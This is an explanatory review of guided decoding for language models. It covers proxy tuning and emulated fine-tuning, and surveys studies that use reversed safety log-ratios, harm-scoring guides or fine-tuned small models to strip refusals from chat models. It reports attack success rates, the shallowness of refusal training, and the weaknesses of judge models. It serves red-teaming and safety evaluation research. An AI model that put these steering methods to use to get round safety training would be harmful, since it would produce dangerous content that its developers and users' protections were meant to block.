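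Most of that improvement came from the contrast between the two models, since the expert alone still produced toxic text for 46.4% of prompts. The method roughly matched the best earlier technique with only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor. An automatic classifier scored toxicity, but human raters also judged the guided text less toxic than GPT-2's and equally fluent.

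Mitchell and colleagues developed emulated fine-tuning to separate what a model learns in pretraining from what it learns in fine-tuning. The method takes a large base model's log-probabilities and adds the difference between those of a small chat model and its base version. For Llama 2, the two 7-billion-parameter models guided the 70-billion-parameter base model. Across three model families, the method closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between small and large chat models. Enlarging only the chat model and its base version mostly improved helpfulness. The results fit the idea that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge and later training shapes how it is used.

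GPT-4 did the scoring, but fact-checking is difficult to automate. GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained an error. Mitchell and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

They also noted that if the small untuned model gives a token a tiny and badly estimated probability, dividing by it can produce an enormous ratio and rank a poor token first. Skipping the adjustment for tokens to which the small chat model gave a low probability did not clearly help. Errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289 at one cut-off but rose to about 0.35 at two stricter ones.

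Proxy tuning uses the same equation as a substitute for training. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with the 7-billion-parameter chat and base versions. On average, this closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and Meta's large chat model on tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety, but results varied widely between tests. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, still far below the chat model's 51.8%, while the guided model did better than the chat model on open-ended questions that invite common misconceptions.

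On a test that prompts a model to continue a list of hateful statements, the large base model produced toxic text 67.4% of the time and the guided version 0.0% of the time. The effect of the small chat model's safety training had carried over to a model ten times its size, without any change to the larger model's weights.

Liu, Han and colleagues also found that the guidance produced the largest increases in words of style and caution, such as "provide" in "I cannot provide". Stronger guidance made answers more truthful, but answers were most informative at a strength of α = 0.4. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that too much of the chat model's tuning makes the guided model decline more questions.

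Proxy tuning can promote tokens that the target model would almost never choose. Liu, Han and colleagues tuned a small model on solutions that mark the final answer with four hash signs, and found the same marker in more than 99.7% of the solutions from the guided large models. DExperts is more restrictive because its software first discards tokens outside the target model's top-p set, so those tokens cannot be chosen whatever the ratio.

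Weak-to-strong search is blockwise selection with the log-ratio as the score. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the log-ratio from a small tuned and untuned pair to improve a stronger model. Its search can keep several partial responses at once. Guidance from a pair of 7-billion-parameter models raised Llama 3 70B Instruct's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%. The small tuned model's own win rate was only about 10%.

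This gain is modest, and GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the competing answers and judged the comparison. The search's performance also depends on the task. Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that it beat token-by-token guidance on summaries, but that token-by-token guidance with a well-chosen strength was better at making film reviews positive. They suggest that changing a review's tone mostly requires swapping single words, while improving a summary requires changing longer passages. Like other blockwise methods, the search is less able than proxy tuning to produce text that the large model rarely generates.

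### Access to probabilities and a shared vocabulary

Adding log-ratios token by token requires the full probabilities of all three models, which hosted services often withhold. Liu, Sap and colleagues could still detoxify a small GPT-3 model when OpenAI's service gave probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens. For GPT-3.5, Liu, Han and colleagues could get probabilities for only five tokens and could not make the model continue a partial response. They therefore tested only multiple-choice questions about recent news, where guidance raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

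*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) analyses a simple substitute for full guidance, the fixed adjustments that some services let users apply to the scores of chosen tokens. The ideal correction depends on the text so far, so a fixed adjustment can only approximate it. The paper's bound on the resulting loss grows in proportion to the error in the correction and to the square root of the response's length. Weak-to-strong search avoids this problem because it needs only text from the large model. It raised the win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a hosted model, from 16.0% to 20.1%.

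Token-by-token guidance also needs a shared vocabulary, because the software adds the logits of matching tokens. Developers often divide text into tokens differently. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) gives the example of the number 122, which is a single token for Llama 3. The token "12" followed by "2" never occurs in Llama 3's tokenized text, so the probability the model gives to "2" after "12" is of little use for estimating how likely 122 is. Models from the same family usually share a vocabulary, which is why the early experiments mostly used families such as GPT-2 and Llama 2.

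Researchers have since found several ways around this. Weak-to-strong search converts the large model's tokens back into text, then splits that text into tokens for the small models. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring* shows how to calculate the probability that one model assigns to text split by another model's tokenizer, either exactly or with a faster approximation, though its experiments apply this to training models rather than to guided decoding.

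Another solution is to convert every model's predictions into predictions of bytes, the units in which computers store text. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) does this to combine models with different vocabularies. This is slower, because if an average token has four bytes, the software must make four predictions where it previously made one.

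*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made the conversion more efficient. For a piece of text such as "hypot", the software finds every valid sequence of tokens that begins with those letters, including sequences whose last token extends past the end of the text. It groups the sequences by the byte that comes next and adds up the probabilities in each group. Only the last few tokens are uncertain, so the list of sequences stays short.

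They then repeated proxy tuning across developers, steering Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model with two 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, one tuned and one untuned. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, although the small tuned model scored only 51.9% by itself. On a test of following instructions, the combination did no better than the small tuned model. The method slows generation and doesn't cover every way of dividing text into tokens, but it works for most current open-weight models even when their vocabularies differ.

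### Reversing the direction

An operator can change the sign of α as easily as its size. Liu, Sap and colleagues demonstrated this with two models tuned on positive and negative film reviews. GPT-2 Large continued neutral prompts in a positive tone about 50% of the time. The share rose to 94% with α = 3.2 and fell to 4% with α = −3.2.

Mitchell and colleagues used the idea to adjust safety by degrees. They tuned one small model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed the two log-ratios in different proportions. The share of harmful responses changed smoothly with the mixture, so an operator could choose a balance that developers normally fix during training.

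The log-ratio of a safety-trained chat model to its base version is a less precise signal, because chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, keep to a format and stop when it has finished, and the log-ratio rewards all of this along with refusing. It still tends to give higher scores to responses that safety training favoured. An operator can in principle minimise a reward instead of maximising it, and *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack based on this idea.

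## Does refusal training leave harmful answers within reach?

A reversed reward, like any other, changes the odds of responses that the target model can already give. How strongly an operator must apply the reward depends on coverage, which is the probability the target model assigns to the responses that the reward favours.

### The price of an unlikely answer

Suppose a model answers a harmful request with probability μ and otherwise refuses, and a reward model scores every harmful answer higher than every refusal by the same amount, Δ. Guidance multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by exp(Δ/β). The two outcomes become equally likely when

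Δ/β = log( (1 − μ) / μ )

An operator who samples without guidance needs 1/μ attempts on average to get one harmful answer.

| Probability of a harmful answer (μ) | Reward advantage for even odds | Average number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.9β | 50 |
| One in 1,000 | 6.9β | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 13.8β | 1 million |
| One in a billion | 20.7β | 1 billion |

Going from the first row to the last takes 20 million times as many samples but only about five times the reward advantage.

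Stronger guidance, meaning a lower β, also amplifies the reward model's errors. If harmful answers score 1 and refusals score 0, β = 0.25 is enough for even odds when μ = 0.02, but β must be about 0.048 when μ is one in a billion. At that strength, scoring a string of nonsense 0.5 too high multiplies the string's odds by about 32,000.

### How much probability remains

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured μ, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls a request's elicitation probability. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without attack prompts, and sampled 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

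| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a request produces a harmful answer within 10,000 attempts, its μ is typically roughly one in 10,000 or more. A reward advantage of about 9.2β is then enough to make a harmful answer as likely as not.

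So many samples also give the judge model many chances to make a mistake. If it mislabelled one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even from a model that always refused. The low figure for Olmo implies that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's refusals, but the rate could differ for other models because they word their refusals differently.

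Direct sampling can't measure much smaller probabilities, so Angell and colleagues sampled from a version of each model in which they had partly suppressed the internal signal linked to refusal. They then weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Estimates from 1,000 of these samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer five times in a trillion, which is too rare to check by direct sampling.

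Small changes in wording can greatly change these probabilities. Another model wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, and the most effective paraphrase of the gender request raised Phi-4's estimated probability to 0.0015. This lowered the reward advantage needed for even odds from 26β to 6.5β. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, but direct sampling showed the same pattern. In 100 attempts per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of a subset of the original requests and to 61% of their most effective paraphrases. A user can therefore improve coverage by rewording a request before applying guidance.

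Angell and colleagues tested only models that answer without reasoning first, so their figures may not carry over to newer reasoning models.

### Choosing tokens instead of sampling whole answers

Guiding a model token by token can find a rare answer with far less computation than repeated sampling. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a toy model that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, where only a string of zeros is acceptable. A string of 30 zeros has a probability of about one in a billion, so drawing whole strings until one is correct takes about 32 billion steps on average.

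If a checker tests after each character whether the text can still end correctly, the software can replace a wrong character at once, and the average falls to 60 steps. A mistake then wastes one character instead of all 30, so the attempts needed for each character add up rather than multiply.

The checker in this example is perfect, but building a good one for harmful answers is difficult. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that the ideal score for a partial response is the probability that it will end in the rare outcome. Before the first token, that probability is μ, so anyone who could compute the score would already know μ. Training a scorer on the target model's own responses would provide, on average, only one positive example per 1/μ samples. If μ is one in a billion, a million responses would almost certainly contain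 no positive examples.

An operator therefore needs an outside signal, which could come from a reward model trained on harmful text from other sources or from the log-ratio between two other models.

An imperfect scorer also has more chances to fail on a long text. If it chooses correctly at 99% of tokens, it gets through five tokens without a mistake 95% of the time, but through 300 tokens only 5% of the time. Software can recover from some mistakes by deleting recent tokens and trying again. Botta and colleagues found that this made a code-writing model more accurate and efficient at generating test cases. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), backtracking also made text guided by a weak value function more coherent, though such gains mostly required more computation.

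### Refusals concentrated in the opening words

The number of tokens that guidance must steer matters as much as how strongly it must steer each one. Suppose refusal training cuts the probability of the harmful continuation to 2% at every token it affects. Forcing one such token adds log 50, or 3.9, to the KL divergence. If training affects only the first five tokens, the total is about 20, and the operator can then switch off the guidance and let the target model write the rest. If it affects all 300 tokens of an answer, the total is about 1,170, and the scorer has to be right throughout.

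In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found evidence that refusal training mostly affects the opening of a response. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Starting a base model's response with a refusal phrase is enough to make the model appear safe. Without such a phrase, the Llama 2 base model answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully. When Qi and colleagues added one, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal usually continues, so later training could produce refusals just by making the opening phrase more likely.

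Qi and colleagues then measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of each chat model and its base model along the text of harmful answers. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. They also gave Llama 2 7B Chat the opening of a harmful answer and let it continue. The share of harmful responses rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens supplied, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with 40. The model still avoided a harmful response in 43% of cases with 40 tokens, so refusal training still had some effect.

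This is partly because people who write example responses for training don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises the text that would follow one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training has little effect on tokens that a model already predicts confidently, and a base model can predict much of a refusal once it has begun. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers. It levelled off at around 0.5, but their proof assumes probabilities close to 1, so the proof describes an idealised case. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of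 Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the pattern to a training signal that weakens at later tokens.

Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage into a refusal could make the rest of the response harmful, even after a long stretch of refusing. Steering a model briefly may therefore work later in a response as well as at the opening.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, cautions that the evidence that refusal training is shallow comes from selected models and settings. The models Qi and colleagues measured are also several generations old.

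### What poor coverage demands of the reward model

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit on how well any method can perform with an imperfect reward model. Let π* be the distribution of responses that the operator would like to match. Their coverage coefficient is

C = E[ π*(y|x) / p(y|x) ], averaged over responses y drawn from π*

A large C means poor coverage. If π* produces only the target model's harmful answers, in their original proportions, then C equals 1/μ. That is 50 when μ = 0.02 and a billion when μ is one in a billion.

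Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses drawn from the target model. Huang and colleagues proved that for any method, and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case in which the average true reward falls short of π*'s by at least

¼ · √C · ε

If true rewards range from 0 to 1 and the operator wants to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, ε must be no more than about 0.057 when μ is 0.02, and no more than about 0.000013 when μ is one in a billion.

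The second requirement is so strict because ε is an average over the target model's usual responses, almost none of which are harmful answers. If a reward model were wrong by a full point about every harmful answer and right about everything else, ε would still be only about 0.00003.

More sampling does not remove this limit. Huang and colleagues derived a guarantee for best-of-N in which the term for reward errors grows as √N · ε. They also designed a method whose guarantee does not get worse as N grows. That guarantee matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, so the method still needs an accurate reward model when coverage is poor.

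The bound describes a worst case, so it doesn't show that guidance will fail on a particular harmful request. A reward model trained on harmful text from other sources may recognise harmful answers well even if the target model almost never writes them. It is also fairly easy to tell a refusal from an attempted answer. Reward errors are a more serious obstacle when the task is to distinguish a procedure that works from a convincing one that doesn't, which is much harder. An operator who can test the results, for example by running code, has information about the true reward that the theorem doesn't account for.

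### Searching for harmful answers

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) introduces Boa, a search tool for finding out whether a model can produce a harmful response under given decoding settings. A response counts only if its probability is above a threshold. Any particular long text is very improbable, so the threshold is relative to the probability of a typical response of the same length. The main experiments accepted responses that were at least one ten-thousandth as probable as a typical one.

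Boa first samples some responses in the ordinary way. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible continuations, using a judge model's scores for partial responses to decide which branches to extend, which makes it a form of guided decoding. It puts extra search effort into unlikely openings because the likely ones are usually refusals.

Lin and colleagues tested eight models on 128 harmful prompts, with a ten-minute limit per prompt. They compared the search with ordinary sampling that processed the same number of tokens. The table shows the share of prompts for which each method found a harmful response. The models used their default decoding settings, except for the Qwen 2.5 models, which used settings based on those for Qwen 3.

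| Model | Ordinary sampling | Boa |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |

The search beat sampling on every model. It doubled the rate for Llama 3.1 8B but added only two or three percentage points for several others.

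Many searches ran out of time. For Llama 3.1 8B, Boa found a harmful response to 31 prompts, ruled one out for 8 and timed out on the other 89 (70%). For Llama 3.1 70B, it found a harmful response to 17 prompts, ruled one out for 58 and timed out on the other 53 (41%). The discovery rates are therefore minimum figures, and a longer search could change how the models rank.

Lowering the probability threshold increased the discovery rate for harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B. The rate was 12.5% when a response had to be at least as probable as a typical one, 24.2% when it could be one ten-thousandth as probable, and 31.3% when it could be one hundred-millionth as probable. These thresholds apply to individual responses, so they don't give the total probability that the model will answer harmfully.

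The decoding settings made a much larger difference. When Lin and colleagues switched Llama 3.1 8B from its default top-p sampling to top-k sampling, the discovery rate exceeded 90% for every k they tried. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 95%, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 removes every alternative, while top-k sampling with k = 10 keeps nine of them, however improbable. Under the default settings, Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 2.3 candidate tokens per step.

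Much of the model's apparent resistance therefore came from a software cut-off that anyone running the model can change. The weights can also matter. For a model given latent adversarial training, a method of hardening refusals, top-k search found harmful responses to only 2.3% of prompts.

The judge is a weak point in these results. Lin and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which rated whether a response supplied what the prompt asked for, not whether the content would work. A search that stops at the first response the judge approves will also stop at responses approved by mistake. Having more branches to try makes this more likely, so the top-k result is especially vulnerable. Lin and colleagues describe Boa as a "falsification tool", meaning it can show that a harmful response exists, but a failed search doesn't prove that the model is safe.

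Search also makes prompt attacks more effective. With attack prompts designed for Qwen 3, greedy decoding gave harmful responses in 13.3% of cases, while Boa found them in 46.9%.

### When the guide writes the text

The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so strong enough guidance could in principle make any model produce any text, unless decoding excludes unlikely tokens. The same is true of a program that picks tokens at random, so a harmful answer produced this way is not enough to show that the model had learned its content.

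The perfect checker in Botta and colleagues' example doesn't need a language model at all. At each position, the software can try every token in the vocabulary and keep one that the checker accepts. The result will meet the requirement, but the checker will have supplied all the information about what to write. Similarly, as β approaches zero in the formula for guided decoding, the reward determines every choice and the target model's probabilities only break ties. With log-ratio guidance, when α is very large, the two small models determine the choice of words and the large model's greater knowledge no longer helps.

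The KL divergence, measured in bits, is a rough measure of how much the guide contributes. One bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Making a one-in-a-billion outcome certain takes about 30 bits. Dictating a 300-token answer to a program that picks at random from GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes about 4,700 bits, or 15.6 per token, so 30 bits is enough to dictate only about two tokens. An answer can therefore be extremely unlikely before guidance and still consist almost entirely of the target model's own knowledge.

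Whether refusal training leaves a harmful answer within reach depends on why the answer was unlikely. The probability that a model gives a working harmful answer is the probability that it complies multiplied by the probability that a compliant answer works. Suppose two models each give a working answer once in a billion attempts. The first complies once in 100 million attempts, and a tenth of its compliant answers work. The second complies in a tenth of attempts, but only one in 100 million of its compliant answers works.

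Guidance must supply 30 bits to make either model give a working answer every time. For the first model, a guide that can only recognise compliance supplies nearly 27 of them, and the model's own knowledge then produces a working answer one time in ten. For the second, such a guide supplies only about 3 bits, and the resulting answers almost never work. Useful guidance for the second model would have to pick out the one working answer among 100 million, which requires either knowledge of the subject or a way to test the results.

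Researchers can tell these cases apart by running the guide without the target model, or by using the same guide on a model that never learned the subject. If the answers are just as good, the target model contributed little. A high rate of harmful compliance, as scored by a judge model, doesn't show how much the target model contributed.

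## How well has guided decoding removed refusals in experiments?

Most of the direct evidence comes from three studies that first appeared in 2024. They used three different guides: a model that scores harm, a chat model's own safety training with its sign reversed, and a small model the researchers fine-tuned to stop refusing. They reported rates of harmful responses from about 1% to 100%, partly because they counted different things. Nearly all the models they steered date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Few researchers have repeated the tests on newer models.

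### Guidance by a model that scores harm

*Probing the Safety Response Boundary of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing guidance by a separate reward model. Its method, jailbreak value decoding, is ordinary tokenwise guidance over the target model's most probable tokens, with harm as the reward. An existing open reward model rated how unsafe each finished answer was, and a scorer built on Llama 2 7B Chat learned to predict that rating from a partial answer.

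Wang and colleagues tried two sources of training data for the scorer: a public collection of safe and harmful answers, and the target model's own answers. When too few of the target's answers were harmful, they used best-of-N sampling to find more. The target's own answers worked better for Llama 2 and Mistral, although most of them were safe.

The experiments tested three chat models on 1,128 harmful questions, which a safety classifier had selected and people had checked. An answer counted as harmful only if it gave concrete content in reply to the question, so agreeing and then refusing did not count. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2 judged the answers first, and people reviewed its judgements. A separate measure recorded whether each response contained a refusal phrase.

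Each model received the questions in three formats. The dialogue format labelled the speakers as a human and an assistant, the question-and-answer format marked only the start of the answer, and the mixed format labelled the human and marked the start of the answer.

| Target model | Format | Harmful answers, unguided | Harmful answers, guided | Refusals, unguided | Refusals, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
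| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dialogue | 0.9% | 1.1% | 99.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Mixed | 6.6% | 28.1% | 84.2% | 21.7% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Question and answer | 19.9% | 39.2% | 50.1% | 22.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Dialogue | 10.3% | 30.3% | 89.7% | 36.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Mixed | 24.3% | 50.3% | 45.4% | 3.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Question and answer | 57.7% | 68.1% | 22.6% | 3.4% |
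| Vicuna 13B | Dialogue | 12.9% | 98.7% | 83.1% | 3.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | Mixed | 60.7% | 96.6% | 17.5% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | Question and answer | 50.4% | 96.6% | 16.8% | 0.0% |

For Llama 2, the format mattered about as much as the guidance. Without guidance, switching from dialogue to question and answer raised the share of harmful answers from 0.9% to 19.9%. Guidance added 19.2 percentage points in the question-and-answer format, 21.5 in the mixed format and 0.2 in the dialogue format.

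None of the three formats was Llama 2's own chat format, which puts special markers around the user's message. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose the format, so users can get the higher rates, but guidance accounts for only part of those rates. The study doesn't show how well guidance works when Llama 2 receives a question in the format Meta trained it on.

A further test suggests why guidance failed in the dialogue format. Wang and colleagues made Llama 2 begin its response by agreeing. It then gave harmful answers to 10.3% of questions without guidance and 28.4% with it. The software could choose only among the target's most probable tokens, and perhaps almost all of those led to refusals at the start of a response in this format. After the fixed opening, more of the available tokens could lead to an answer.

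For Llama 2 and Mistral, guidance always reduced refusals by more than it increased harmful answers. In the mixed format, it cut Llama 2's refusals by 62.5 points and raised its harmful answers by 21.5 points. At least half of Llama 2's guided responses contained neither a refusal phrase nor concrete harmful content.

Some responses no longer made sense. Slightly stronger guidance raised Llama 2's harmful answers in the mixed format from 22.9% to the 28.1% in the table, but further increases made text unreadable before it became fully harmful. For one question, very strong guidance turned a clear refusal into a garbled one. Wang and colleagues interpret such cases as a sign that the model is robust to that particular question, but the cases also fit the pattern of reward over-optimisation.

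A concrete answer may be false or useless. One response that Wang and colleagues present as a success states a named person's remaining mortgage balance, which the model almost certainly invented. In another example, the guided response to a question about embezzlement recommended a lab coat and a false moustache. The unguided response had urged the user to have a conscience, and the scorer rated the guided one as more harmful.

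The results may also slightly overstate how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues chose a different guidance strength for each model and reported results from whichever source of training data worked better.

### Reversing a chat model's safety training

In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou and colleagues guided the text without a trained scorer, by subtracting the log-ratio between a chat model and its base version. At each step, this favoured tokens that safety training had made less likely.

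In this method the base model writes the text, and the software uses the chat model only to determine which way to steer the output. The experiments therefore test whether publishing a safety-trained model alongside its base version lets an attacker make the base version more harmful. They don't test whether guidance can overcome refusals in the model being steered, since a base model has had no refusal training. A developer who releases only the chat model withholds the base model, which the method also needs.

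Zhou and colleagues used four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. They drew 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests from each of three datasets, sampled responses five times, and scored them with two automatic judges. This gave 48 combinations of model pair, dataset, request type and judge. They mainly compared the guided base model with the same model unguided, and instructed both to behave maliciously.

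Guidance gave the highest harmful rate in 43 of the 48 combinations. For Llama 2, the average was 37.0%, compared with 21.3% for the prompted base model and 2.1% for the chat model under a malicious instruction. Zhou and colleagues describe the method as doubling the harmfulness of base models, but their averages include harmless requests. Averaging the published rates separately for each type of request gives a different picture:

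| Model family | Harmful requests, prompted base | Harmful requests, guided | Harmless requests, prompted base | Harmless requests, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 32% | 43% | 7% | 22% |
| Llama 2 | 32% | 46% | 11% | 28% |
| Mistral | 27% | 38% | 3% | 16% |
| Alpaca | 42% | 62% | 13% | 53% |

Guidance raised the rate of harmful replies to harmful requests by a third to a half. The relative increase was larger for harmless requests, where an attacker gains little from a harmful reply. Zhou and colleagues explain that the malicious instruction can lead the model to open with something harmful whatever the question, and the rest of the response follows from that opening.

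Guidance came first in every combination except five of the 12 that involved harmful requests scored by OpenAI's moderation tool.

Part of the gain did not depend on a safety-trained model. Zhou and colleagues also contrasted the base model under a malicious instruction with the same model under a benign one. For Llama 2, this raised the average on harmful requests from 32% to 38%, compared with 46% when they used the chat model for the contrast.

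Guided decoding worked about as well with a chat model tuned from a different base model. Vicuna, which its developers tuned from Llama 1, uses the same vocabulary as Llama 2. The Llama 2 base model had an average harmful rate of 41.3% across all requests with Vicuna as the contrasting model, and 42.2% with Llama 2's own chat model at the same guidance strength.

As Zhou and colleagues strengthened the guidance, the rate of harmful responses typically rose and then fell, which they compare to reward over-optimisation. They saw a related effect when they trained chat models from a single base model, varying how strongly the training favoured safe answers. Their claim that safer models are more dangerous when reversed held only up to a point. Within that range, reversing a safer model produced more harmful text, even more than training a model directly to be harmful. With the strongest safety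 training, reversal was much less effective than direct training at producing harmful text and tended to give very short responses.

### Guidance by a small model that does not refuse

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, steered the safety-trained model itself. They applied the arithmetic of proxy tuning to Meta's larger chat models. The log-ratio came from two small models, Llama 2 7B Chat and a copy they had fine-tuned on harmful questions and answers until it rarely refused.

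The main tests used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful questions. A response counted as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

| Model | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 7B guide alone | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, unguided | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, fine-tuned guide | 99.4% | 99.0% |
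| Llama 2 13B Chat, base model as guide | 39.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, unguided | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, fine-tuned guide | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, base model as guide | 35.7% | 35.0% |

Guidance almost eliminated refusals in both large models, but the small model that guided them rarely refused on its own either. The attack transferred the behaviour of the small model, whose weights had been altered, to a large model without changing the large model's weights. This avoids the expense of fine-tuning the large model, but someone still has to fine-tune the small one or find a copy that others have already altered.

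When Zhao and colleagues used the ordinary Llama 2 7B base model in place of the fine-tuned one, the success rate was between 35% and 40%, compared with around 1% without guidance and the headline figure of 99%. This is the better estimate of what guidance achieved with models as Meta released them.

The guide can be very small. A fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model, which other researchers had pruned from Llama 2 7B, brought the attack success rate on AdvBench to 74.0% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

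Zhao and colleagues also report success rates above 99% for models from other developers, but these models already complied with most AdvBench instructions without guidance. By the same refusal-phrase test, InternLM 20B complied with 92.1%, Vicuna 13B with 85.0% and Baichuan2 13B with 67.7%. Of the five targets in the main tests, only the two Llama 2 models refused consistently enough for guidance to have many refusals to remove.

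### What a success rate counts

Zhao and colleagues' data show how misleading a refusal-phrase test can be. They also had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5 for a random 30% of the examples. The table compares, on AdvBench, guidance with a form of repeated sampling that tries many decoding settings for each question and keeps the most successful response.

| Target and method | No refusal phrase | GPT-4 harm rating |
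|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, best of 20 temperatures | 94.0% | 2.43 |
| Llama 2 13B, base model as guide | 39.8% | 3.44 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned guide | 99.4% | 3.84 |
| Llama 2 70B, best of 9 top-k settings | 61.9% | 1.13 |
| Llama 2 70B, base model as guide | 35.7% | 3.36 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned guide | 99.2% | 4.07 |

Repeated sampling does much better than the untuned guide on the phrase test but worse on GPT-4's ratings. With the 70-billion-parameter model, sampling avoided the listed phrases in 61.9% of cases, but its average rating was only 1.13, compared with 1.00 for the same model without intervention. Most of the responses that the phrase test counted as successes must have been refusals that used other wording or text with no harmful content.

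The ratings also have problems. Zhao and colleagues report averages between 0.3 and 0.6 for a few other methods, even though the scale starts at 1. Small differences in this column therefore deserve little weight.

Zhao and colleagues also paid people to rate 100 responses from the guided 13-billion-parameter model. The raters agreed with the phrase test about success in every case. This is weaker evidence for the test than it seems, because the test had already counted about 99% of such responses as successes, and a rater who called every response a success would have agreed almost as often. Human and GPT-4 ratings of how harmful the responses were had a correlation of 0.47, which the paper calls strong but is moderate at best. The human scores were also pushed up because the researchers kept the higher of two ratings for each response.

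Better judges exist, but they also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels on two datasets. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks whether the response answers each one. It agreed with the human labels in 92.3% of cases on one dataset and counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. If that error rate held for a model that never complied, the measured success rate would be 5.8%.

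The second dataset contains no plain refusals. People had labelled 73 of its 330 responses as successful attacks. A judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench agreed with them in 85.5% of cases, but only 64.7% of the responses it counted as successful were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it counted about 85 responses as successful, some 30 of them wrongly. Its total was close to the human total of 73 only because it also missed about 18 real successes.

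This dataset is more relevant to guided decoding, which often produces text that neither refuses nor answers. A judge that handles plain refusals well may do much worse on a response that agrees and then goes off topic. Mu warns that both datasets are moderately sized and English-only, and that each came from researchers who had also built one of the six judges.

Moderation tools are also an imperfect measure because, as Mu points out, they detect harmful content rather than answers to harmful requests. They can flag an insult that helps no one and may miss useful instructions written in neutral language. Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool, whose input is only the response, and Llama Guard, whose input also includes the request. On one set of harmful requests, the harmful rate for the guided Llama 2 base model was 35.5% according to OpenAI's tool and 60.2% according to Llama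 Guard.

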